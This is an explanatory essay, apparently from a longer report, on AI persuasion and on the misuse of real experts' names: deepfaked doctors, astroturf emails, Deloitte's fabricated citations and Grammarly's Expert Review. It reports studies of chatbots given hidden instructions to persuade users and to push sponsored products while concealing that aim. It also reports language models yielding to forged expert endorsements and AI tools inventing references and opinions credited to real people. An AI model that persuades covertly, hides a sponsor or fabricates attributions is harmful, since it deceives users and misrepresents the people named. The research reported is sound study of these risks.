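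The AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it can provide. It wrote 294 words per reply, compared with the debaters' 54, and answered almost at once. When the researchers limited it to the debaters' length and speed, its lead over debaters who had trained against it disappeared. Across groups of persuaders, the average number of checkable claims per conversation predicted nearly all the differences in persuasion. The number of accurate claims was a weaker predictor, and people could barely tell which partners had been inaccurate. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

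These people had agreed to a long conversation about the subject, but in ordinary use it may hardly come up, as Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) found in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built their own chatbot service and recruited 3,160 registered voters to use it. After four weeks, one group's chatbot received secret instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally. A second group used the ordinary chatbot for the same eight weeks and then had one conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view. A third group used the ordinary chatbot and had a neutral conversation at the end.

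Eight weeks of covert argument about basic income moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to about 1 percentage point in a vote on the policy. The single open conversation moved it by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points. Four in ten people in the covert group never saw an argument about basic income, even after the researchers added features to the service to steer people towards economics. Where the chatbot did mention basic income, it typically wrote 54 words about it, compared with 212 in the open conversation. Users whose conversations offered more openings for the subject saw more than twice as many arguments as those with few, but were no more persuaded.

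People in the covert persuasion group also found the chatbot slightly more biased and were less willing to recommend it. Only the open conversation persuaded people, although they saw it as a far more obvious attempt to do so.

### What the name is still worth to a sponsor

Suppose the solvent makers' association has a good case and an audience willing to talk about degreasers for 15 minutes. These results suggest it should let a model argue openly in its own name rather than impersonate an expert. Even a bad case might do well in such a conversation, since people responded more to the number of claims than to their accuracy.

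Few people, however, will spend fifteen minutes on a trade association's message. Calder's name can help, because an editor may run a professor's essay and readers may share it, just as people were most willing to share a message that Fauci endorsed. The name also influences people who read only the headline and byline. And readers can't judge the degreaser's safety for themselves, whereas they could judge the policy questions in the experiments. So the name probably helps a sponsor most when the product is technical, the readers are hurried and the argument is weak.

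Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, had 2,012 people choose an e-book to keep from a catalogue in which a random fifth of the titles were secretly "sponsored". Of those who used an ordinary search page that put sponsored books near the top, 22.4% chose one, about what chance would produce. Of those who used a chatbot instructed to promote the sponsored books, 61.2% did.

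A warning and a "Sponsored" label reduced that only to 55.5%, a drop that was not statistically significant. When the researchers told the chatbot to hide its intentions, the figure fell to 40.7%, because subtle promotion is weaker. Hiding them did make the promotion harder to spot. On the researchers' measure of how well people spotted the promoted books, the score was 9.5% for the subtle chatbot, compared with 17.9% for the openly enthusiastic one and 35.1% for the labelled one.

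An e-book is a low-stakes choice, and a shopping chatbot has little reputation for independence to lose. Disclosure might hurt Calder's endorsement more, because a line naming the association would make her seem less trustworthy, even if readers still saw her as an expert.

### The missing experiment

No experiment seems to have combined a real expert's name, AI-written text and a hidden sponsor. Nor does any seem to have tested a forged endorsement by a real expert for its effect on what people believe. Each of the closest studies has some of the parts:

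| Study | Expert or public figure | AI-written text | Hidden sponsor | What it measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abu-Akel and colleagues | Real, with genuine support | No | No | Willingness to share |
| Herbold and colleagues | Real, with invented answers | Yes | No | Whether the answer seemed authentic |
| Gallegos and colleagues | Unnamed "policy expert" | Yes | No | Change in support for a policy |
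| Salvi and colleagues | None | Yes | Yes | Choice of product |

The missing study would not be hard to design. A real toxicologist would let researchers put her name on an essay she had not written, about a fictional degreaser. Participants would rate how safe they thought the degreaser was before and after reading. One third would see the toxicologist's byline, one third the byline of an invented doctor with the same title, and one third no byline. Half of each group would read a sound argument and half a flawed one. Half of each group would also see a line naming the sponsor.

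Comparing the real toxicologist with the invented doctor would separate the effect of her reputation from the effect of a title. The flawed essays would test whether a name makes bad arguments about a product more persuasive, and the sponsor line would test how much of the name's influence remains once the sponsor is disclosed.

The study would need to be large. Gallegos and colleagues planned for 500 people per label, enough to have an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point difference. The number needed grows with the square of the precision, so detecting the 1-point difference they observed would take

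500 × (3 / 1)² = 4,500 people per byline

or 13,500 for the three bylines. Finding out whether the name helps flawed arguments more than sound ones would probably take more. That is within reach, since Hackenburg and colleagues collected almost 19,000 conversations.

The product has to be imaginary because telling people the truth afterwards may not undo the effect. When Salvi and colleagues revealed the sponsorship, the share of people keeping their book instead of taking $1 fell by only about 5 percentage points in the groups where the chatbot had promoted the sponsored books, and most people who had kept their book still wanted it.

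### Language models defer to experts too

A chatbot that searches the web for an answer about the degreaser may read the essay before any person does. In *Who Endorsed It?*, Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam (2026) tested how 11 openly available models respond to expert opinion. They gave the models multiple-choice questions in algebra, law and medicine, and added one line saying someone thought a particular answer was right. The line gave no reasons, and the person's rank varied. On the medical questions, it ranged from first-year medical student to board-certified physician.

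On one set of medical exam questions, a small version of the model DeepSeek-R1 answered 54.3% correctly without help. When a line in the prompt endorsed a wrong answer, the model's accuracy fell by 1.9 points if the endorser was a first-year student, 9.3 if it was a chief resident and 35.6, to 18.7%, if it was a physician. The model also became more confident as its accuracy fell. Other models mostly followed the same pattern. Some that did badly on algebra questions improved even when the endorsed answer was wrong, which suggests that part of the change in accuracy was noise.

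Deferring to a physician isn't foolish in itself. When the physician endorsed the right answer, the same model's accuracy rose to 92.4%. If p is the share of endorsements that are right, following them pays when

0.924p + 0.187(1 − p) > 0.543

which holds whenever p is above about 0.48. Real physicians presumably do better than that on exam questions, so the habit serves the model well until someone invents the endorsements. Human readers are in much the same position.

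Larger models may be harder to sway. The models in this test had at most 32 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading commercial models are thought to have. When Nahar and colleagues gave their comments to GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the models' ratings barely changed with the label. But those labels only distinguished humans from AI and did not mention expertise.

Mammen and colleagues also found a way to reduce the deference. They recorded a model's internal activity while it processed correct answers in the style of a top expert and in the style of a beginner, and took the difference. When a physician had endorsed a wrong answer, subtracting that difference from the model's activity as it worked on the questions brought its accuracy back towards normal. The recorded answers contained no titles, so these models may respond to expert-sounding prose much as they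 do to an expert's title. If so, an essay in Calder's style could earn some of their deference without her name on it.

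## Paid promotion under the names of real experts

Viewers of supplement videos on TikTok tend to be in a hurry, and the videos' arguments tend to be weak, which makes an expert's name useful to a sponsor. Some of the best-documented cases of borrowed authority are deepfakes of this kind, in which someone has used AI to make or alter footage so that a real person appears to say things they never said. As with the degreaser essay, someone has to supply the expert's words. A link beside the video leads to a shop.

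A video can involve a seller, a marketer who promotes the product for a commission, someone who makes the video, and a platform that shows it. All of them can gain from a sale, and each can blame the others when the expert complains. Some companies sell the imitation itself, as Grammarly did with its Expert Review feature, but these videos use it only to advertise something else.

### Thermometer leg

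On 11 August 2025 a colleague at the University of Liverpool emailed Professor David Taylor-Robinson to ask whether he knew he was on TikTok. Taylor-Robinson, a children's public health doctor who studies inequality, doesn't use the app. *Revealed* (2025), an investigation by the British fact-checking organisation Full Fact, describes what he found. Someone had altered footage of his talk at a Public Health England conference so that he appeared to speak about "thermometer leg", supposedly a menopause symptom in which women who overheat at night stick a leg out from under the covers. Other videos used footage of him appearing before a parliamentary committee that May.

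At the end of the thermometer leg video, the fake professor recommended a menopause probiotic from Wellness Nest, a US supplement company, and mentioned a link in the account's profile. He also said that women he worked with often slept better within weeks. The forger used Taylor-Robinson's face and title but made up the clinical experience, since he isn't a menopause expert.

The university reported the videos to TikTok, which replied that it had found no violations. Taylor-Robinson and his children then reported them too. A couple of days later TikTok agreed that the videos broke its rules but only limited their visibility and stopped recommending them. The Health Foundation, a charity that funds Full Fact's health work, told Full Fact about the problem. TikTok permanently banned the account after Full Fact emailed on 24 September, more than six weeks after the colleague's message. By then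 the thermometer leg video had more than 365,000 views, 7,691 likes and 2,878 bookmarks. TikTok blamed a moderation error for the delay.

Some viewers believed the video. One commented that she was going through exactly this, and another that the products sounded worth trying but expensive. A friend told Taylor-Robinson that his wife had nearly fallen for it before their daughter said it was obviously fake.

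TikTok's published figures make its moderation look much better than this. Science Feedback's *Beware of AI-generated doctors giving health advice on social media* (2026) cites the company's report for July to September 2025, when the university was complaining. Of the rule-breaking content that TikTok removed, 99.3% came down before anyone reported it. But that figure excludes any video that is still up because TikTok never noticed it, or checked it and wrongly cleared it.

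The same account posted eight fake videos of Duncan Selbie, the former chief executive of Public Health England, who had spoken at the same conference. Selbie called the imitation amazing and the content "total nonsense". Another video appeared to be a crude fake of the Russian economist Natalia Zubarevich, in which she discussed menopause in both American and British accents. The forger seems to have chosen people because footage of them was available, rather than for their expertise. Universities and conferences put a lot of this footage online, and journals publish the text that makes scholars easy to imitate in writing.

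Full Fact found fakes on other TikTok accounts too. Michael Eisenberg, a urologist at Stanford, Aditi Nerurkar, a stress specialist at Harvard, and Mary-Frances O'Connor, a psychologist in Arizona, confirmed that videos of them were fake. Accounts on Facebook, Instagram, X and YouTube that linked to Wellness Nest or used its name had also posted apparent deepfakes. Google, which owns YouTube, added labels saying that the videos on one account were altered or synthetic. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, said it removes harmful misinformation, but Full Fact could see no action against the accounts it had reported. X had not replied when the investigation came out.

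### Who was paid

Online shops often pay outsiders to bring in customers, a practice known as affiliate marketing. Each affiliate gets a link containing a personal code. When a customer follows the link and buys something, the shop uses the code to credit the affiliate with a share of the price. The affiliate decides how to promote the product and typically earns nothing without a sale.

The sums can be small and still worth having. Suppose one in 5,000 viewers of the thermometer leg video had bought a £30 product, and the affiliate's share was 20%:

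365,000 × 1/5,000 × £30 × 0.20 = £438

The shop gets the other £1,752, whether or not it knows about the video. The purchase rate, price and share in this example are invented, but someone who can make such videos cheaply can make many.

Wellness Nest runs an affiliate programme. Many of the accounts posting deepfakes linked to its website, and some of the links contained what looked like a referral code. The company told Full Fact that the accounts were "100% unaffiliated with Wellness Nest". In July 2025 the French newspaper *20 Minutes* had reported on similar fakes, also linked to the company, of well-known French people. Wellness Nest responded in a blog post that it had never used AI-generated content, that it had strict rules for affiliates, and that it was a small team that couldn't monitor affiliates around the world.

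These statements can both be true. Anyone can put a company's name in an account handle, and the people behind these accounts may never have joined the programme, though that would leave the apparent referral codes unexplained. Full Fact could not establish whether the links belonged to the programme, whether they had produced any sales, or whether some affiliates signed up through a third party. Wellness Nest did not answer Full Fact's questions about the links and the sales, how the company enforced its rules, or whether it had dropped any affiliates for posting deepfakes.

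There is good evidence that the videos were false and sent viewers to the shop, but none that anyone was paid for them. Records of any payments probably exist, because an affiliate programme has to track which codes earned commissions. Only the keeper of those records could connect a particular video to a payment, and it has little commercial reason to look. TikTok can see the account but not the sale, and customers see only the shop. Whether a seller is legally responsible for its affiliates is a separate question.

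### Doctors in advertisements, 2024 to 2026

Scammers were using doctors' identities before they had AI. Taiwan FactCheck Center's *Doctors Impersonated, Patients Misled* describes years of stolen names and photographs, fake Facebook pages and fraudulent shopping websites. Scammers in Taiwan now also copy voices and video, and the people they impersonate include the head of Taipei Veterans General Hospital.

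In Britain, BMJ Group's *The BMJ investigates the rise of videos* reported in July 2024 that deepfakes of the television doctors Hilary Jones, Michael Mosley and Rangan Chatterjee were being used to sell supposed remedies for high blood pressure and diabetes, as well as hemp gummies. Jones was employing a specialist to find the fakes and try to get them removed, but said they reappeared the next day under another name. The retired doctor John Cormack, who helped with the investigation, said making videos costs far less than developing a product that works. In 2025, the year after Mosley died, the radio station LBC found new deepfakes of him with links to Wellness Nest products.

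In February 2026 Science Feedback described 18 TikTok accounts that it had found in a few hours, all showing AI-generated doctors. Several imitated real doctors, including the orthopaedic surgeons Paul Zalzal and Brad Weening, who host the podcast *Talking With Docs*, and the weight-loss doctor Garth Davis. Most of the accounts had hundreds of thousands of followers, but most weren't openly selling anything.

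Science Feedback suspects that the accounts made money from their large audiences. TikTok's Creator Rewards Program pays for popular videos longer than a minute, from accounts with at least 10,000 followers and 100,000 views in the past 30 days. Several of the accounts had far more followers than that. People can also sell accounts with large followings to buyers who use them for scams or propaganda. Science Feedback inferred both explanations from the accounts' size and did not find any payments. If they are right, the doctor's face was there to attract viewers, and nobody was paying for the medical claims, though TikTok may have been paying for the views. TikTok removed the accounts that broke its impersonation rule after Science Feedback reported them.

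In a larger case, investigators got much closer to the seller. Silverman (2026), in *The doctors weren't real. The €400 million business was*, traced many health advertisements on Meta's platforms to Kilo grupė, a company in Vilnius, Lithuania. He worked with six newsrooms besides his own publication, Indicator. The network they describe sells diet apps, supplements and devices, and includes Kilo's subsidiaries, business partners and companies it has invested in. Most of the experts in the advertisements, more than 70, were invented, but companies in the network also used the names and likenesses of real physicians without permission.

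Kilo's money is easier to trace because the company publishes accounts. It reported revenue of €404.3 million in 2025, and Indicator's *Inside the Kiloverse* puts its marketing spending that year at €221.5 million. Just seven Facebook pages linked to Kilo ran more than 135,000 advertisements. The newsrooms analysed over 30,000 of them, which Meta had shown 443 million times in the European Union at an estimated cost of $4.5 million to $7.5 million, or 1 to 1.7 cents per showing.

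Meta earned money each time it showed one of these advertisements, whether or not the viewer bought anything. TikTok gained only attention from the thermometer leg video, which was an ordinary post. A Meta spokesman declined to comment on the record and pointed to the company's advertising standards, which advertisers must follow.

A seller who invents a doctor avoids the risk that a real one will see the advertisement and complain. "Dr. Elizabeth Hartman", an endocrinologist quoted in more than 3,000 of the Kilo-linked advertisements, appeared with at least 40 different faces. Maldita.es' *From Doctors to Healers* (2026) found 232 Facebook accounts, some of them posing as doctors, that used AI-generated content to direct their followers to buy supplements, guides and books. But a careful buyer who looks up an invented doctor will find no record of her. Some advertisers compromise by attaching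 an invented doctor to a real institution. Full Fact's *Fake AI doctors endorse weight loss patches on social media* examined videos of supposed clinicians from Guy's and St Thomas', a London hospital trust, which said that nobody by those names worked there.

Wannenmacher (2026) reports in *Hirschhausen-Deepfakes* that the consumer-protection site Watchlist Internet counted about 4,700 AI forgeries of the German doctor and television presenter Eckart von Hirschhausen. Fake advertisements featuring him kept appearing even after a court ruling against Meta.

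None of these numbers measures how common the practice is. Watchlist Internet counted copies of one famous man, Science Feedback searched TikTok for doctors' advice, and Indicator and its partners studied one commercial network. To estimate a rate, someone would need to take a random sample of health advertisements or videos and check with every expert shown in them. Reporters also hear more often from television doctors and from professors whose universities have press offices than from family doctors with a few lectures online.

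### Public comments in residents' names

The best-known recent case involving text concerns the names of ordinary residents, not experts. In June 2025 the board of the air-quality regulator for much of Southern California voted 7–5 to reject rules that would have added fees to new gas furnaces and water heaters. The board had received tens of thousands of emails, while most items on its agenda draw fewer than ten comments.

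*AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, a *Los Angeles Times* investigation that GovTech republished, found that more than 20,000 of the emails opposing the rules had come through CiviClick, a company that sells software for advocacy campaigns and advertises its use of AI. Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant, took credit for the campaign but did not answer questions about who had paid for it. He is a partner at a lobbying firm whose clients include Sempra, the parent of the region's gas utility. This shows a possible interest in the campaign but does not establish that Sempra paid for it.

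The regulator's staff were suspicious, so they contacted a small number of the supposed writers and got five replies. Two people said they had sent their emails, and three said they knew nothing about them. If the five were a random sample, the 95% interval for the share of people who hadn't written would run from about 15% to 95%, or roughly 3,000 to 19,000 of the 20,000 emails. The sample probably wasn't random, since people who hadn't written may have been more or less likely to reply. The regulator said it had too few answers to draw a definite conclusion.

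It is also unclear what the AI did. GovTech's headline calls the comments AI-generated, but the article says nobody has established how the campaign used AI. Planning Magazine wrote more cautiously in June 2026 that an AI platform "may have helped generate" the emails. CiviClick denies sending any email without consent or using AI to fabricate messages. Its chief executive has said the campaign contacted more than half a million people from its database of advocates. Some residents may have clicked a button and forgotten, but that wouldn't mean they had written or even read the email that went out.

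CleanTechnica's *California lawmakers urge attorney general to investigate AI astroturf campaign* (March 2026) reported that state lawmakers wanted an official inquiry ("astroturf" means fake grassroots support). California Environmental Voters, a group that supported the rules, said the funder and the number of people affected were still unknown. There have been similar complaints elsewhere. In an opinion piece carried by ArcaMax, critics of these campaigns say that ten San Francisco Bay Area residents called emails sent in their names "forged". In North Carolina, local officials checked messages supporting a gas pipeline, and some of the supposed senders denied sending them. Most of these accounts come from opponents of the gas industry, who have their own interest in the dispute, but the three denials in Southern California come from the regulator's records.

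A resident's email has a different kind of authority from a toxicologist's essay. Board members read it to learn what people want, not whether furnaces cause asthma, and 20,000 emails suggest that many people want the same thing. As with the three forged toxicologists, the effect depends on the number of supposed writers, but here they outnumbered the usual commenters by thousands to one.

The emails may not have decided the vote. It would have gone the other way if two members had changed sides, and people inside the agency thought the emails had almost certainly influenced it. But about 250 people also joined the meeting, many of them worried about the cost, and a federal prosecutor had threatened to sue if the rules passed. According to Klink, almost 40 local governments also opposed the rules.

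### Articles and papers in experts' names

Academics have found papers they did not write published under their names. In 2025, Diomidis Spinellis, a professor of software engineering in Athens, reported that a little-known journal had published an apparently AI-generated article under his name. He then examined the journal's 53 articles with the fewest in-text citations and judged at least 48 of them to be AI-generated. Some carried the names of researchers at prestigious universities. Spinellis concluded that the journal was using such articles to improve its standing and attract authors.

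None of these cases is quite like the degreaser essay, in which a paying client orders an opinion piece or a review in a real expert's name. The Monsanto review came close in some respects, but its three signatories had agreed to sign. The lack of a closer match does not show that such essays are rare, because they would be much harder to notice than the other forgeries. A deepfake usually starts from real footage, which a viewer may recognise. Twenty thousand emails attract attention because there are so many of them, and a supplement video needs a link to a shop. An essay on a health website needs no link, since the trade association only wants readers to feel relaxed about the degreaser. Only Calder can be certain that the essay is false, and she would have to come across it first.

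### False citations in the Deloitte report

Experts can also lose control of their names without anyone intending it. In December 2024 Australia's employment department hired the consulting firm Deloitte for an independent review of the computer system behind the Targeted Compliance Framework, which penalises people on welfare who miss their obligations. The department wanted to know whether the system worked as intended, and nobody was paying for a particular answer. Deloitte delivered a 237-page report in July 2025.

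Chris Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at Sydney University, noticed that a Deloitte report cited a book attributed to Lisa Burton Crawford, a professor of public and constitutional law at the same university. He had never heard of the book, and its title was outside her field. He said that either an AI had hallucinated the book or it was "the world's best kept secret" (Paoli, 2025, *Deloitte was caught using AI in $290,000 report*).

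Emails that the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations released under freedom-of-information law show that the report credited Crawford with two books that do not exist and cited them on six pages. It also cited an article by Carolyn Adams that did not appear to exist, and gave the wrong title for a real article by Terry Carney. According to the complaint to the department, Deloitte used Carney's article to support a point about system design, but the article argues against excessive conditions on welfare. The report also contained a made-up quotation from a federal court judgment.

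Deloitte explained the cause in a letter that the Department of Finance released. Just before delivering the report, its staff had given ChatGPT and MyAssist, the firm's own AI system, a full list of sources and the draft citations, and asked the tools to complete the citations in the required style. Staff then checked the results and corrected some errors but missed others. A language model can easily fill a gap in a reference with plausible details. Crawford had written blog posts with titles similar to those of the imaginary books, so the tools may have turned the posts into books and added a publisher and page numbers.

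Nobody at Deloitte had a particular reason to want Crawford's endorsement, and the letter describes carelessness, not impersonation. But the effect on readers who trusted the footnotes was much the same as if someone had forged them. A constitutional law scholar appeared to have written a book about Centrelink, Australia's welfare agency, and the report appeared to rest partly on her findings. Only someone who already knew her work was likely to spot the problem.

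This is the best documented of these cases because Deloitte admitted the error in writing and two government departments released the correspondence. The parties still disagree about whether Deloitte told its client, the employment department, what had caused the error. Deloitte told the finance department that it had, but the employment department replied that nobody had ever told it AI was responsible. The employment department also noted Deloitte's admission that staff had broken the firm's own policy on telling clients about AI use, and asked for the final payment of A$97,587.11 back. Deloitte agreed to refund it. Barbara Pocock, an Australian senator, thought the firm should return the whole fee.

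Deloitte sent a corrected version in September 2025 and said that the findings and recommendations had not changed. Its covering letter mentions a new disclosure about an AI tool that the department had approved for analysing computer code, but no disclosure about the tools that had produced the false citations. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations' web page, *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review Final Report* (2025), describes the changes as "a small number of corrections to references and footnotes".

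## Products that sell advice under experts' names

Grammarly, a writing assistant best known for checking grammar, deliberately attached experts' names to machine-written advice, whereas Deloitte's tools had attached Lisa Burton Crawford's name to two nonexistent books by accident. Grammarly's Expert Review feature ran from August 2025 to March 2026 and commented on customers' drafts under the names of novelists, scientists, scholars and journalists. Unlike the solvent makers, Grammarly had no position to promote, but the names helped to sell the tool.

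### What a Grammarly user saw

Julia Angwin, an investigative journalist, describes Grammarly's Expert Review feature in her *Class Action Complaint* (2026) against Superhuman, the company that owns Grammarly. When a user opened a draft and clicked the Expert Review icon, the program displayed "reading your text", then "finding experts to review your piece", and then "Applying ideas from" followed by a name. Angwin's name appeared with a short biography, which mentioned that she had been a Pulitzer Prize finalist.

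An expert's name then appeared beside a passage of the draft with a few words of advice, such as "Sharpen the opening" or "Lead with personal stake". Clicking on the comment opened a longer suggestion, which Grammarly described as "inspired" by the expert. A button inserted an example of the change into the draft. Once the user accepted it, nothing in the text showed where it came from. Angwin's name might therefore lead Grammarly's customers to trust the advice, but their readers never saw her name.

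Angwin describes a tool for subscribers paying $12 a month. But *Expert Review*, Grammarly's product page from when the feature was live, offered free users up to five suggestions a day and subscribers an unlimited number. The page also invited users to type in the names of experts they wanted. That option may not have lasted, or may not have worked everywhere. Casey Newton reports in *Grammarly turned me into an AI editor against my will and I hate it* that in March 2026 he could only click on topics and take whichever experts came up.

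The experts included Stephen King, the psychologist Steven Pinker, the technology journalists Kara Swisher and Kashmir Hill, and a former member of the US Federal Trade Commission. Some were dead, such as the astronomer Carl Sagan and the writer bell hooks. Lesser-known academics appeared too, according to Times Higher Education's *Grammarly faces lawsuit over AI tool using academics’ identities* (2026). Grammarly appears to have asked none of them. Angwin estimates that hundreds of people were affected.

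Superhuman does not seem to have drawn up a list of names itself. Its chief executive, Shishir Mehrotra, said in The Verge's *Confronting the CEO of the AI company that impersonated me* that the names came straight from popular language models. He said the process was the same as asking a chatbot who could best comment on a draft and then having it write comments based on those people's work. The company kept logs of these exchanges but had not tagged them by name, so it could not readily count how often it had used any one person's name.

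### Discovery and withdrawal

The feature attracted little attention until 4 March 2026, when Wired reported that it was giving feedback in the names of dead professors. *Grammarly's sloppelganger saga* (Bonifield, 2026) describes how reporters at The Verge then ran drafts of their articles through the tool and immediately found four of their colleagues among the experts, including the editor-in-chief, Nilay Patel. Newton, a former Verge editor who now writes the newsletter Platformer, learnt from their story that the tool had used his name too (Bonifield, 2026).

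The company first defended the feature. Alex Gay, a Superhuman vice president, told The Verge that the experts appeared because their published work was publicly available and widely cited. On Grammarly's support page, the company described the references to experts as informational and denied any affiliation or endorsement. By 10 March it had set up an email address for experts who wanted to opt out.

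An opt-out only helps people who know that someone is using their name. Angwin found out from Newton's article, but an obscure academic whom no reporter had mentioned would have had to guess. Experts who had died, such as Sagan, could not email to opt out.

On 11 March Superhuman disabled Expert Review, and Mehrotra apologised on LinkedIn. Angwin sued the same day. When Patel suggested in their interview that the lawsuit had prompted the withdrawal, Mehrotra replied that the company had announced the withdrawal "well before" Angwin sued. Times Higher Education also reports that the announcement came first, but only earlier that day.

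Mehrotra said that a product manager and a couple of engineers had built Expert Review, that the feature was "buried" and hardly anyone used it, and that it had taken months for anyone to find it. But Grammarly has about 40 million daily users, so even one in 10,000 would be 4,000 people a day. The slow discovery is also weak evidence of low use, because these names appeared only on individual customers' screens, while anyone, including the professor's colleagues, can come across a deepfake on TikTok.

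Superhuman has since promised a redesign that lets experts choose whether to take part. In *Go 1.0*, an undated post on the company's blog, Silverstein announces that paying customers can build their own AI assistants, called agents. The ready-made agents he describes include a fact-checker and an email assistant, but no expert reviewer.

### Citing an idea and inventing a judgement

Mehrotra's defence depends on distinguishing attribution from impersonation. He argued that people who publish want others to use their work, and that whoever uses it should credit them by name. Each suggestion named a person and a specific work that had inspired it, with a link. Mehrotra said that counting credit to a source as exploiting someone's name would "break the internet", and would have meant that Patel could not discuss him on a podcast before he agreed to appear.

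He is right about ordinary citation. Suppose a Grammarly user is writing about cleaning products, and the tool points out that Ruth Calder's solvent survey found vapour building up in closed kitchens. This doesn't require her permission, and the user can look up the survey. The tool might also point out that a paragraph relies on the workplace limit, which Calder has argued against using for homes. This applies her idea, perhaps badly, to a text she has never seen, but the user can still compare the comment with what she wrote.

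Suppose the tool puts the advice "Cut this" beside a paragraph about toddlers, under the name "Ruth Calder". The user can't check that advice against her publications, because it judges a draft she has never read. The tool has invented an opinion for her, just as the solvent makers did.

Some of the real suggestions came closer to citing the expert's work than others. Newton tested the tool on a colleague's article about a protest. A comment under the name of John Carreyrou, the journalist who exposed the blood-testing company Theranos, recommended opening with sensory detail, such as a chant echoing off glass towers, and credited the vivid storytelling in his book *Bad Blood*. A reader can check whether the book is vivid, but the advice to imitate it in the protest article came only from the model.

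Patel's case is worse for the company. A comment under his name advised adding "emotional or stakes-based words" to a headline and credited *The Vergecast*, a podcast he hosts. Patel said that he had never given such advice in more than 15 years as an editor, and that the podcast isn't about editing headlines. When he asked what the tool was attributing to him, Mehrotra answered that the suggestion was based on Patel's work but was bad.

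Mehrotra also undermined this defence by agreeing with Patel that nobody can work out how a person edits from their finished work. He said that a good version of the feature would need the expert's help. A published article rarely shows what the editor cut or why. The defence assumes that the suggestions came from the experts' work. If the work could not supply them, the credit was inaccurate even when the link worked.

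Bonifield found source links that were broken or led to unrelated articles. Others led to archived copies of paywalled Verge stories, which also contained no editing advice. According to The Decoder, some experts' descriptions listed outdated job titles.

These examples come from journalists who were angry about the feature and may have chosen its worst moments. Carleton College's *Grammarly Revisited* gives a milder example. Given an old philosophy paper, the tool suggested illustrating Socrates's argument with a modern example and credited the idea to the philosopher John Dewey, who died in 1952. The college's reviewer thought the advice was reasonable but didn't require an expert. If most suggestions were like that, the names added authority but little information.

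Mehrotra compared the tool to a podcast host who reads someone's work and tells listeners what he takes from it. Patel replied that the host's conclusion is clearly the host's own. Grammarly could have made its advice clearly its own by writing "Grammarly suggests opening with a scene, as John Carreyrou does in *Bad Blood*". Carreyrou would have received the same credit, and the company would have taken responsibility for the advice. Newton remarks that plenty of people want to write like Carreyrou and nobody is trying to write like Grammarly, so this wording might have been less appealing to users.

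Newton admits that anyone can ask an ordinary chatbot to edit a draft the way he would, and it will do so without his permission and without paying him. He still considers Expert Review worse, though by less than he would like, because Grammarly turned this ability into a feature and charged for it. It also matters who brings up the name. People who ask a chatbot to imitate Newton know they are getting an imitation, while an Expert Review user could click one button and be shown Angwin's name without having thought of her.

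Stephen Downes, who writes about education and technology, sees a difference between editing in the style of the journalism scholar Jay Rosen and painting in the style of Picasso, but finds it hard to define. One possible difference is that an edit credited to Rosen is a judgement on someone's work, which people value because they think he would make it, whereas a painting in Picasso's style does not convey what Picasso thinks.

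### What a disclaimer can correct

Accounts of Grammarly's disclaimers differ. Newton found one a few hundred words down a support page, Bonifield describes a "subtle" one in the side panel, and Mehrotra said there were disclosures at the top and bottom of the panel and beside every link. All three could be right, since they describe different places. But the most prominent thing on the screen was a name next to a comment. The Decoder reported that in Google Docs the suggestions looked like comments from real users. A name on a Google Docs comment normally shows who wrote it.

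Other signals worked against the disclaimers. The names had a checkmark icon much like those social networks use for verified accounts, and nobody has explained what it meant. The product page compared using the tool to having "trusted expert reviewers by your side". The company's online store labeled Grammarly's *Expert Review* "Verified". The company uses that word for agents that people have reviewed for quality and support, but a customer could easily have thought it referred to the experts.

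A customer could believe that Angwin wrote the comment, or only that it is the kind of thing she would say. A notice denying any affiliation corrects the first belief but not the second, which the word "inspired" encourages. Patel was one of the few people who could have known that the second belief was also wrong in his case.

No one seems to have tested what Grammarly's users believed. Earlier experiments give some reason to doubt that small notices do much, since a "Sponsored" label and a warning barely reduced the share of shoppers who chose the promoted books. Researchers could test the disclaimer cheaply by showing people the same suggestions with and without it, then asking whether Angwin had read the draft and whether she would give this advice. They could also count how many suggestions people accepted, and repeat the test with no name attached. If the disclaimer corrected people's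 beliefs about Angwin but they still accepted more advice with her name on it than without it, her name would still be influencing them.

### Expert clones made with consent

John Kaag, a philosopher at the University of Massachusetts Lowell, made a chatbot about Henry David Thoreau's *Walden* for the company Rebind. He told Times Higher Education that he spent 30 hours recording his thoughts on the book and his answers to questions about it. Rebind commissions such commentary under contract. Its software inserts the expert's words verbatim into a conversation with the reader and credits the expert.

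Kaag's control comes mostly from the recording. If he talked for all 30 hours at an ordinary 150 words a minute, he produced

30 × 60 × 150 = 270,000 words

which is more than twice the length of *Walden*. A library of that size probably covers most of what readers ask about one book, so the software has less need to guess at his views. The book also won't change. Kaag dismissed Grammarly's defence as "garbage", though he has an interest in the comparison, since he helped to make a rival kind of product.

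Superhuman lets experts choose to take part. Mehrotra told Patel that they can build an agent for the company's store, decide how it behaves and earn money under a 70/30 revenue split, presumably with the larger share going to the expert, as in most app stores. Some have already done so. An expert who builds an agent can teach it what their published work leaves out, such as how they would edit a draft.

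Patel asked why the company had used his name for free if it had such a system, and Mehrotra replied that the system did not exist when the team built Expert Review. But by October 2025 Superhuman was offering agents from partners, including Radical Candor, a management-advice business. For about five months the company ran them alongside Expert Review, which used other experts' names without asking. Asking experts for permission is not especially difficult, either. Bonifield notes that after the journalist Wes Fenlon found his name in Expert Review, another AI company asked him for permission to use it in the same way.

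### What consent leaves unsolved

A clone that uses only the expert's own words can go wrong in fewer ways, but it can still choose the wrong words. If a parent asked about a kitchen floor, the software might play a real recording of Calder talking about factories.

A clone that writes its own sentences can make worse mistakes, even when the expert has helped. Daniel Dennett cooperated with the researchers who built his model, and it still produced the absurd answer about chimpanzees. That answer did no harm in an experiment, but a paying customer might act on one like it. A revenue split doesn't settle who is responsible for the mistake.

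Nor can the expert read everything before it goes out, as the signer of a ghostwritten text should. If Calder's clone gave 1,000 answers a day and she spent a minute on each, she would be reading for nearly 17 hours. She could check a random sample instead. Suppose 2% of the answers misrepresent her and she reads 50. The chance that she sees at least one of the bad ones is

1 − 0.98^50 ≈ 0.64

so more than a third of the time she would find nothing wrong. Her consent covers the clone in general, and she has not approved most of what it tells people.

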